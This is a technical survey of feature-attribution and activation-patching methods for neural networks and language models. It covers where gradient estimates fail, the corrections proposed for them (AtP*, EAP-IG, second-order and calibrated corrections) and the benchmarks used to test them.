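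### Reducing the number of model runs

SmoothGrad needs about 50 forward and backward passes, however many inputs there are. Occlusion needs one forward pass for each input or patch, and LIME typically needs thousands of forward passes. Ribeiro and colleagues took about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception image network with LIME, compared with under 3 seconds for a random forest with 5,000 samples. Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every possible mask, which means 16,384 masks for 14 features and about 10¹⁸ for 60.

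A method with access to gradients needs fewer samples. Agarwal and colleagues prove bounds in which the number of samples grows with log d for SmoothGrad and with d log d for C-LIME, where d is the number of features. In practice, both methods needed far fewer samples than the bounds suggest, and SmoothGrad still converged faster.

Recent work has made it possible to estimate Shapley values with much less computation. OddSHAP, a method by Fumagalli and colleagues, runs the model on each mask and its complement, subtracts one output from the other to isolate the odd part, and fits a model only to that part. With about 100 model runs per feature, it had the best average rank of the 11 estimators in their comparison. Its advantage was clearest on the four problems with 60 or more features, where it had the lowest error every time. An earlier method called RegressionMSR was more accurate on the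 two neural networks in the comparison, which had 14 and 16 features.

Most estimators decide which masks to use before seeing any outputs. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new mask for the information it is expected to give about the Shapley values. Choosing masks this way is slow, so the method suits cases where each run takes a lot of computation, such as retraining a model without one of its features. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) combines adaptive selection with OddSHAP's restriction to the odd part and cuts the extra computation by a factor of up to 1,634. It beat non-adaptive estimators at equal total computing time when each model run took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand runs were enough, which makes adaptive selection practical for ordinary neural networks.

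These estimators don't help with C because they approach the exact Shapley values with fewer runs, and for C those values are 0. OddSHAP also discards the even part by design, and C has only an even part.

### More realistic replacements

A photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because of the square itself rather than the loss of what it covers. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) makes the same criticism of blurring, and instead fills the gap with plausible content from an image-generating model, a technique called inpainting. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) applies this to LIME with a method called LILI, which fills switched-off patches using an inpainting model called LaMa and leaves the rest of LIME unchanged. LILI can also enlarge the masked area, which should help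 to remove traces of an object around its edges.

*Activation-Deactivation* (2025) objects that inpainting adds a second black-box model to the explanation of the first. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) tests how much this matters. The study removes objects from scenes and measures how descriptions by people and by vision–language models change. Because the result might reflect what the inpainting model tends to draw, and that model might alter parts of the image outside the mask, the study repeated the removals with a very different inpainting model. The gap between people and models remained statistically significant. Repeating a sample of removals with a second inpainting model is a sensible check for anyone who uses inpainting.

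Realistic replacements also change what the scores mean. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two definitions of v(S). The interventional one sets missing features to reference values regardless of the remaining features. The conditional one averages the output over values plausible given the remaining features, which is roughly what inpainting aims for. The two agree in general only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version, but assume independence to make it easier to compute.

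When features are strongly related, each definition has a drawback. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, with an average of 0, and the model computes f = x₁. At (1, 1), the interventional Shapley values are 1 and 0, but computing them requires running the model on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data. The conditional values are 0.5 and 0.5 because x₁ can be inferred from x₂, so x₂ gets half the credit even though the model ignores it.

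For C, using only realistic replacements can remove the effect entirely. If the two inputs always match in the data, the only plausible replacement for a missing x₁ is the value of x₂, which restores the match and leaves the output at 0. Occlusion, Shapley values and the pair score are then all zero. Detecting that the model compares its inputs requires testing a mismatched pair, even though such a pair is unrealistic.

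## Estimating the effect of components inside language models

Replacing part of an input and rerunning the model shows how much the output depends on that part. Researchers apply the same test to components inside language models, such as attention heads and feed-forward neurons, to find which ones produce a particular behaviour. A large model has too many components to test one by one, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients. These estimates can be zero for the same reasons that saliency scores can.

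### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching compares two prompts. In a common test, which I will call the name task, the clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Sally", so neither name is a better continuation than the other. The output is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

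1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every component's activation.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, but replace one component's activation with the stored one and recompute everything that depends on it.
3. Subtract the output of the ordinary clean run.

Write a for the component's activation on the clean prompt, a′ for its activation on the corrupted prompt, and M for the output of the clean run as a function of this one activation. The effect of the patch is

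Δ = M(a′) − M(a)

Each component needs its own run. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a single 1,024-token prompt.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear approximation:

Δ̂ = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

Attribution patching uses two forward passes and one backward pass in total to estimate the effect of patching each component. The estimate equals gradient times input with the corrupted activation as the baseline and the sign reversed, so it is zero in the same cases. Suppose the rest of the network computes B from an activation that is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Activation patching gives −1, but attribution patching gives −2 × 0 = 0. For A, with activations of 1 and 0, activation patching gives 1 and attribution patching gives 0. C gives the same two results when only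 one of its two inputs is patched.

One can also start from the corrupted run and insert clean activations. This tests whether a component's clean value is enough to restore the behaviour, rather than whether the behaviour depends on it. For B, the gradient at the corrupted activation is 1, so the estimate is 2, which is no longer zero but is twice the true effect of 1.

The choice of output can make the estimated effect of every component zero. Some researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a patch moves the model's predictions. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) points out that attribution patching can't use this output, because the clean run is a turning point of the divergence, where its gradient is zero. The same problem arose for Fisher Scope.

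### When attention saturates

An attention head scores each available token by comparing the token's key with a query, a list of numbers from the current position. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. Kramár and colleagues note that if only one key changes, the softmax reduces to the logistic function of z, where z is now that token's score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other scores.

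Suppose z is 8 on the clean prompt and the corrupted key lowers it to −2. The attention weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, a change of −0.880. But the slope at z = 8 is only 0.000335, so the linear approximation predicts a change of −0.003. If moving all the attention away from this token would lower the logit difference by 2, the patch lowers it by 1.76, but attribution patching estimates a fall of only 0.007. Starting from the corrupted run is much more accurate here, because the slope at z = −2 is 0.105, which predicts a change of 1.05 when the actual change is 0.88.

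AtP*, the method of Kramár and colleagues, repairs this by recomputing the attention weights with the patched query or key. It uses the gradient only from the weights onwards:

Δ̂ = (patched weights − clean weights) · ∂M/∂weights

In the example, this gives a fall of 1.76, which is exact if the rest of the network is linear. The recomputation takes little computation because changing one key leaves the other tokens' weights in the same proportions to each other. Doing it for all queries and keys takes less computation in total than two forward passes.

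On a prompt about which country a city is in, attribution patching in Pythia-12B gave low ranks to many queries and keys with large true effects. In many of these cases the patch changed the attention weights a lot, as expected if saturation caused the misses. Recomputing the attention weights removed most of the misses.

### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through the running sum that every layer adds to, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating either one can make the estimated total effect far too small, even though no gradient is zero.

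Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect, which runs through a single later layer, is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01.

AtP* has a second fix for this, called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, then sums the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 24-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer leaves 0, and blocking any of the other 22 leaves 0.01. The final estimate is therefore 1.22/23 = 0.053. This is only half the true effect, but it may rank the component high enough for someone to test it directly.

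Kramár and colleagues looked at the three neurons that GradDrop helped most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which fits this explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. The cancellation also depends on the pair of prompts, so GradDrop helps less when results are averaged over many pairs.

### Averaging gradients: EAP-IG and EAP-GP

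Many studies score the connections between components instead. An edge carries the output of component u to the input of component v, and edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of corrupting it as

(a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where L is a loss, such as the negative logit difference, and ∇ᵥL is its gradient with respect to v's input. The highest-scoring edges form a circuit, a small part of the network that should reproduce the behaviour by itself. To test this, researchers corrupt every edge outside the circuit. If the output is then m, and the full model gives b on the clean prompt and b′ on the corrupted one, the circuit's faithfulness is (m − b′)/(b − b′). A value of 1 means that the circuit preserves the whole behaviour.

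EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, applies Integrated Gradients to this formula. It blends the clean and corrupted token embeddings in five proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. In the attention example, if z moves evenly from −2 to 8, the five gradients average 0.075. The estimated change in weight is then −0.751, compared with −0.003 from the clean gradient alone.

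They tested it on six tasks using GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. One task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet … are". EAP's circuits preserved none of this behaviour until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first feed-forward layer too low. EAP-IG avoided the problem. On the name task, however, both methods' circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by actual patching exceeded 0.8.

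Hanna and colleagues also compared the scores with the true effects, and the results show that better circuits don't necessarily mean better estimates. EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with the true effects on every task, but its errors weren't consistently smaller than EAP's. It was worse at ranking all the edges but better at ranking roughly the top 50, which matter most for a circuit.

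A much simpler method, averaging only the clean and corrupted gradients, matched EAP-IG on five of the six tasks. This two-point average is exact for A because A is quadratic. It's also exact for B with activations of 2 and 0, but only because the corner is halfway between them.

All components change together along EAP-IG's path, so it misses C when both inputs go from 1 to 0, as Integrated Gradients does with a baseline of (0, 0). Activation patching changes only one component, which gives an effect of 1.

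Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, object to the straight path for another reason. For an edge in GPT-2, they found that the gradient was nearly zero in the first and last fifths of the path. Their method starts at the clean activation and repeatedly steps in the direction that brings the model's output closest to its corrupted output. It averages the gradients at the points it reaches, then multiplies by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. These are the results for GPT-2 small with 2.5% of the edges kept:

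| Method | Faithfulness, name task | Faithfulness, year task | Time, name task |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

(In the year task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.)

The improvement on the name task is large, but flat stretches of a path don't necessarily cause errors. Integrated Gradients gets B right even though half the path is flat. Averaging over only the steep half and multiplying by the full distance would double the estimate. EAP-GP multiplies by the full straight-line difference even though its points lie on a different path, so its scores needn't add up to the actual change in output. I therefore suspect it ranks edges better without estimating their effects better. It also can't take a first step where the gradient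 is exactly zero, as at A's minimum or on B's plateau, because the gradient that should set the step's direction is zero there too.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, ask how large the error of attribution patching is for a given component. With δ = a′ − a, Taylor's theorem splits it into two parts:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½·δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

H is the Hessian of the output with respect to the component's activation. The remainder Φ is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the patch. For small patches the Hessian term dominates, and one Hessian–vector product is enough to compute it. Adding this term to Δ̂ gives the corrected estimate.

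For larger patches, a multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps. It recomputes the gradient and the Hessian term at the start of each step and adds up the results:

Δ̂ = Σ [∇M(aₖ)·δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ/(2K²)]

Here aₖ is the activation at the start of step k. Using K steps divides the bound on the remainder by K², so five steps reduce it to a twenty-fifth.

The size of the Hessian term relative to the first estimate gives a reliability score:

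R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

A score near 0 means curvature hardly changes the estimate. At 1, the correction is as large as the estimate and could cancel or double it. The formula is undefined when the estimate is zero, so Zhang and Wang set R to infinity in that case, which flags every exact zero for further attention.

The next table compares the methods on A, B, C and the attention example. For C, the patch changes one input, but the corrupted prompt changes both.

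| Method | A: 1 to 0 | B: 2 to 0 | C: one input | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.880 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.003 |
| Five blended gradients, as in EAP-IG | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.751 |
| Second-order, one step | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.020 |
| Second-order, five steps | 1 | −0.8 | 1 | −0.950 |

One step is exact for A and C but leaves the estimate for B at zero, as the Hessian did for inputs. B has a reliability score of infinity, but so does a component that the rest of the network ignores, and both estimates are still zero after one step. The attention example has a score of 5, which correctly indicates a problem, but one step recovers only about 2% of the effect. On a plateau, the improvement comes from the extra steps rather than the second derivatives.

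Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads in several models. For the five heads with the largest true effects, they averaged the absolute errors and divided by the range of true effects. In the table, "Facts" means completing factual statements. The last column gives the results of applying Integrated Gradients to one head at a time.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated Gradients, ten steps |
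|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| GPT-2, years | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

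On the name task with Pythia-410M, a single correction step more than doubles the error. The patches are so large that the curvature at the starting point poorly predicts the curvature along the rest of the path, and the correction overshoots. Five steps bring the error below its original level. Anyone who uses the one-step version should therefore check a few components by actual patching first.

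Five steps take the same number of backward passes as ten-step Integrated Gradients, and the errors are usually similar. The results on facts are puzzling. With enough steps, both methods should converge to the true effect, but their estimates are close to each other and still 40% to 64% off. The cause could be too few steps or a difference between what the estimates and the direct measurements compute.

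An estimation error can change a conclusion about a circuit. In GPT-2, head L4H11 (head 11 of layer 4, counting from zero) has a true effect of 0.765 on the name task, the 7th largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th, so a search that kept the top 20 would miss it. One correction step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score is (0.404 − 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32, above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend.

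That threshold is deliberately generous. On Pythia-410M, it flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the flagged components, and report 97% of the full improvement for 28% of the computation on GPT-2. But the reliability score contains δᵀHδ, so computing the score already provides the one-step correction. The score is more useful for deciding which components need five steps or an actual patch.

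Computing the corrections one component at a time is slow, so Zhang and Wang describe computing them all from a single product of the full Hessian and the list of all patch differences. Taken literally, this method adds each component's interactions with all the others to its own curvature. For C, when both inputs go from 1 to 0, the interactions cancel the curvature, so both corrections are zero. A separate product for each input gives the correct value of 1.

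### Why curvature at the component doesn't predict the error

It might seem enough to look at how sharply the component's own activation function bends. Take a neuron with input z and activation function f, and let g be everything the network does afterwards. The output is g(f(z)), and its second derivative is

g″(f(z))·f′(z)² + g′(f(z))·f″(z)

The neuron's own curvature, f″, appears only in the second term, where it is multiplied by the slope of the later network. The first term comes entirely from curvature in the later network. If f is a straight line and the later network computes A, the neuron has no curvature, but the second derivative of the output isn't zero.

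Across three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the second derivative of the output was 2 to 66 times as large as f″, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with ½·f″(z)·δ² produced errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction. This is not an entirely fair test of local curvature, because the formula omits the factor g′ that even the local term needs. But rescaling could not recover the g″ term, which depends on the later layers.

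A neuron's own activation function can add avoidable error to attribution patching. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for neuron values before the activation function and 4.3% for values after it. Actual patching gives the same effect at either point, so it makes sense to estimate the effect after the function.

### The disagreement over GIM

Some methods keep the single backward pass but change its rules. RelP, from 2025, replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduced GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), which adjusts the temperature of the softmax when computing its gradient, treats the scale factor in layer normalization as a constant, and normalizes the gradients.

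The temperature change targets what the paper calls attention self-repair. Suppose two tokens carry the same useful information and each have an attention score of 5, while a third carries none and has a score of 0. The two useful tokens together receive 99.7% of the attention. Lowering one of their scores to −5 shifts its weight to the other, so the total falls only to 99.3%, but lowering both reduces it to 1.3%. The gradient of the total with respect to each score is almost zero because the other useful token receives most of the lost weight. A higher temperature evens out the weights, and doubling it makes each gradient in this example more than five times as large.

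The paper reports state-of-the-art results in finding circuits. However, Zhang and Wang found that on 12 of 13 tasks, GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching at estimating the effects of single heads. On the name task with GPT-2, GIM's error was 54.71%, compared with 18.07% for attribution patching.

The attention example explains how both results can be right. Patching only one of the two scores has almost no effect, so a method that assigns it a large effect overestimates what that patch does. But a method that ignores both tokens would leave them out of the circuit, which would then lose the behaviour. Activation patching can also miss a component that matters when later layers compensate for the patch, which makes it a questionable standard for a method designed to account for interactions.

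The evidence against GIM is also less consistent than it appears from the 12 tasks. In another comparison, Zhang and Wang measured the error over all the attention heads in Pythia-410M instead of the top five. GIM reduced it from 4.4% to 2.6%, AtP* to 2.9%, and the one-step correction to 1.0%. They mention only the change to the softmax when describing how they implemented GIM, and they didn't include GIM in their tests of whole circuits. I would not use GIM's scores to estimate the effect of a single patch, but these results don't count against using it to find circuits.

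### Learning the errors from a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces a different approach, Guided-AP, which measures some of the errors and uses them to predict the rest, either within a single prompt or across many prompts.

Within a prompt, the errors in many components' estimates tend to have the same sign. Guided-AP sorts the components into eight groups by the size of their estimates and patches a small sample from each group. It adds the median error of this sample to every estimate it hasn't checked, then uses its remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 patches per layer in Gemma-2-9B, the average error for neurons was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time was used only to check the largest estimates.

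The sample has to represent ordinary components. When the researchers took the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead, the correction usually made the results worse.

This shifts the score of every unchecked component by the same amount, so a neuron on a plateau, whose zero is misleading, still has the same score as a neuron that has no effect on the output. The average error can fall substantially without correcting the most important omission.

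A component's errors tend to be similar on prompts of the same kind, so Guided-AP can learn a separate correction for each component. It patches components on some calibration prompts, averages the error in each one's estimated effect, and adds this to the component's average estimate on new prompts. On factual statements, this lowered the error in the estimated average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. The researchers project that, in the cases where the correction helps, calibration saves as much computation as it uses after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

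On the name task with Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raised the error by 52%. The researchers attribute this to how the method picks calibration measurements. It starts with the largest estimates on each prompt, so the measured errors may not represent a component's usual error. For the same reason, the method is unlikely to measure a head whose gradient is always near zero, even if that head matters. On the factual task, only 13% to 18% of heads received any measurements.

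Zhang, Zheng and Wang also tried estimating the errors from curvature, which doesn't require a large first estimate. They multiply the patch differences by random signs before computing a Hessian–vector product, so that interactions between components average out. For C, the result is 0 when the signs are equal and 4 when they are opposite, and half the average is the true effect of 1. This version lowered the error on factual averages by only 46%, but it improved the estimates on the Qwen2.5-7B name task, which the measured corrections had made worse. It still gives an estimate of zero on a plateau.

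### A procedure for finding components that matter

These methods work best in combination, with cheap estimates to narrow the search and actual patching to confirm the results.

1. **Screen.** Choose a clean and a corrupted prompt, and use a logit difference as the output. Run attribution patching from the clean run and again from the corrupted run, and keep any component that scores highly in either. For queries and keys, recompute the attention weights. For neurons, use the values after the activation function. For whole layers, which are few and often far from linear, skip the estimates and patch them directly.
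2. **Flag.** Discard components whose activations are the same on both prompts, because patching them can't change anything. Compute the Hessian term for the others, and flag those with a reliability score above 0.3 and a correction large enough to affect the ranking. Also flag components with an estimate near zero if their activations differ a lot between the prompts, even if the Hessian term is zero.
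3. **Correct.** Apply the five-step version to the flagged components, one at a time. If there are too many, start with those that earlier work or the model's structure gives reason to suspect.
4. **Measure.** Patch the components on the resulting shortlist, starting with the largest estimates. This removes false alarms, but it can't find a component that never reached the list.
5. **Test the remainder.** Patch random groups of the components left out. Kramár and colleagues compare groups that contain a given component with groups that don't, and use the difference to set an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of anything missed. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so it's worth patching suspected substitutes or matching components together as well.

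## Testing whether an alternative is more accurate

For components inside a language model, researchers can measure an estimate's error by comparing it with the true effect of a chosen change, which they get by actually patching the component. Scores for inputs are harder to check because methods differ in which change their scores describe. If an alternative gives a nonzero score where the gradient gave zero, that is little evidence that it is more accurate, since random scores would also be nonzero. Researchers mainly use three tests: they remove the highest-scoring inputs, retrain the model after removing them, or randomise the model's weights.

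### Removing the highest-scoring inputs

A removal test ranks the inputs by score, replaces the top ones with a neutral value such as grey, and measures how far the output falls. A steep fall suggests the method found inputs the model depends on. The reverse test starts from a blurred image and restores the top inputs first. Both tests use only the ranking, so they can't show whether the sizes of the scores are right.

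Infidelity, the measure from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, does test the sizes of the scores. It multiplies each score by the change in its input and adds up the products. The sum is the predicted change in output, which it compares with the actual change. It then averages the squared error over many input changes. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the result depends on which changes are included. Function A shows how much that choice matters. At x = 1, its gradient is 0, and its Integrated Gradients score from a baseline of 0 is −1.

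| Lower x by | Actual rise in output | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gradient is more accurate for steps shorter than 0.5, and Integrated Gradients is more accurate for longer ones. A benchmark that adds slight noise will therefore tend to favour the gradient, and one that blacks out pixels Integrated Gradients, even if both methods work as intended.

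Removal tests, like occlusion, show the model unfamiliar images, and Wang and colleagues note that it is difficult to separate the effect of that unfamiliarity from the effect of losing an important input. Tests can also contradict each other. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which the method that ranked highest by one measure of faithfulness often ranked lowest by another.

### Retraining after removal

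ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with the unfamiliar images by training new models on them. Hooker and colleagues introduced it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

1. Compute the scores for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of each image's pixels with an uninformative value, starting with the highest-scoring ones.
3. Train a new network on the altered images. Hooker and colleagues repeat this five times for each method and share of pixels.
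4. Compare its accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal.

If accuracy falls further than after random removal, the scores identified informative pixels. If it doesn't fall, the removed pixels may have been uninformative, or other pixels may carry the same information. Hooker and colleagues warn that accuracy might not drop until every copy of a redundant feature is removed.

The early results were unfavourable to several popular methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It tested Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP (a Shapley-value method based on DeepLIFT) and Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back. When the pixels ranked highest by these three methods were removed, new networks kept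 their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Removing the pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM and three other methods did lower accuracy. But smoothing the maps of one of those other methods improved its result to match Grad-CAM's.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; revised version at a 2026 workshop) finds a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and a related test, ROAD. Blurring a map can't add information about the model, so if it raises the map's score, the increase is an artifact of the test. One likely reason for the bias is that neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so removing a compact patch destroys more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels. Researchers still use ROAR widely, but a good score for a smooth map is weak evidence that the map is accurate unless they compare the map with equally smooth alternatives.

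*GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR has a more basic limit because it measures the retrained models instead of the original one. Suppose a network recognises cats by the left eye. If an attribution correctly highlights that eye and ROAR removes it, the new network can learn to use the right eye and be just as accurate. ROAR therefore reveals more about which features are informative in the dataset than about which ones a particular model uses.

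### Randomising the weights

A map that explains a trained network should change when the network's weights change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, tests this in two ways. The first test replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compares the new maps with the original. The second trains another network on the same images with shuffled labels, until it has memorised over 95% of the labels, and compares the two networks' maps.

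In 2018, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and a method that combines it with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were mixed. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input's shape stays visible in the map.

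Later work has made these verdicts less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the data. On specially built tasks, where only one of several objects in an image determines the label, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation pass. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises starting the randomization at the output layer.

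The result of a randomisation test can also depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network and tested a relevance-propagation method called SplitLRP. The rank correlation between the old and new maps was about 1.00, which suggests that the method fails the test, but their structural similarity (SSIM) was only about 0.5. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps from before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative values can have a high cosine similarity even when they highlight different places.

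Researchers still use the test, but with more caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* treats it as one diagnostic among several, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing the 2022 critique. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied the test to Aurora, a weather-forecasting model, and says that an attribution must pass to be trustworthy, but that passing is not enough to establish scientific validity.

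A method can pass the weight-randomisation test and still miss an input that matters, as the gradient does for function A. This function can be written as (x − w)², with a learned weight of w = 1. At x = 1 the gradient is 0, and if randomising w changes it to 3, the gradient becomes −4. The gradient passes because it depends on the weight, but its original score of 0 misses the effect of setting x to 0, which raises the output from 0 to 1.

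A test with a known answer provides stronger evidence. For text classifiers, Sarpong and Commey recommend inserting certain words into the training data as shortcuts to the label, confirming that the trained model relies on them, and checking whether the method ranks them near the top. Yang and colleagues' image benchmark uses planted patterns in a similar way. Each such test covers one kind of dependence, so the planted shortcut should resemble the fault the user is looking for.

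### Plain gradients in trained networks

In *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) challenge the assumption that sensitivity and importance are the same. Their experiments show that gradients do not necessarily find the features responsible for a prediction. This confirms that the problem isn't limited to small examples like A, B and C, but it doesn't mean that gradients usually fail.

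Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a more specific comparison in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They collected mistakes that small Qwen3 language models made on four benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, coding and long tasks with software tools. For each mistake, four other language models proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. The researchers then looked for an alternative token that would lead to a correct answer, and attributed the logit difference between the wrong token and this alternative to the input tokens.

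The methods were compared on 60 random cases by masking the highest-scoring input tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Cases in which the model dropped the wrong token | Share of total score in the top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% | 52% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% | 51% |
| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% | 44% |

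The plain gradient needed about twice as many tokens and failed in two cases. This is good evidence that relevance propagation ranks tokens better for this purpose, but it doesn't show that the gradient's failures came from zeros. AttnLRP and CP-LRP also give signed scores, which can separate tokens that favour the mistake from tokens that oppose it, while the size of a gradient can't. The test counts any change of first choice as a success, even if the new token is also wrong. The method of finding alternatives also excluded most benchmark failures, since only 17% to 41% of the failures on each benchmark had a suitable pair of tokens.

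Tan and colleagues also give an example in which a small model was told to write a travel plan without commas but used one. The gradient gave its highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while the other two methods gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas". Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the gradient is less faithful. But elsewhere they argue that the model made this mistake because it gave the instruction too little weight. If so, a faithful saliency map needn't highlight the instruction, even if a person would.

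Plain gradients do better in other comparisons, such as Liu and colleagues' tests against Integrated Gradients on language models. They can also do well on simple tabular data when the question is about small changes to the input.

### What complete and linear methods can't reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that some popular alternatives can't reliably answer certain questions about such nearby changes. The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

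Suppose someone sees only the attribution scores and has to choose between two descriptions of how the output behaves while one feature stays within a distance δ of its current value. For example, the output might rise with the feature or fall with it. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Baseline:** at least part of the baseline distribution lies outside that range. A black image or a training dataset usually meets this condition.
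- **Rich model class:** the model could follow either description inside the range and continue outside it as a piecewise linear function. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

The theorem then states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer across all models that fit the first description. Sensitivity is the corresponding probability for models that fit the second. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both. If a rule is right at least 90% of the time for every rising model, it is therefore right at most 10% of the time for some falling model.

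The reason is easiest to see with one feature. By completeness, its score is then the whole change in output, whatever happens elsewhere. These four functions have an input of 1 and a baseline of 0:

| Function | Complete score | Gradient at 1 | Behaviour near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 1 | 1 | Rises |
| Slope 3 up to x = 0.5, then slope −1 (with f(0) = 0) | 1 | −1 | Falls |
| Slope 2 up to x = 0.5, then flat (with f(0) = 0) | 1 | 0 | Flat |
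| f(x) = 1 everywhere | 0 | 0 | Flat |

The first three functions have the same score even though they behave differently near the input, while the last two behave identically there but have different scores. The proof constructs such functions for any two descriptions and any score. It can handle more features by using a model that depends on only one of them, because linearity then gives that feature the score it would have alone.

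This is a worst-case result, but the problem can also be common. One example is the set of models f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and a baseline that is equally likely to be 0.87 or −0.87. The complete score is about 0.24a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so they have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and about 4.1, which happens for 31% of the models.

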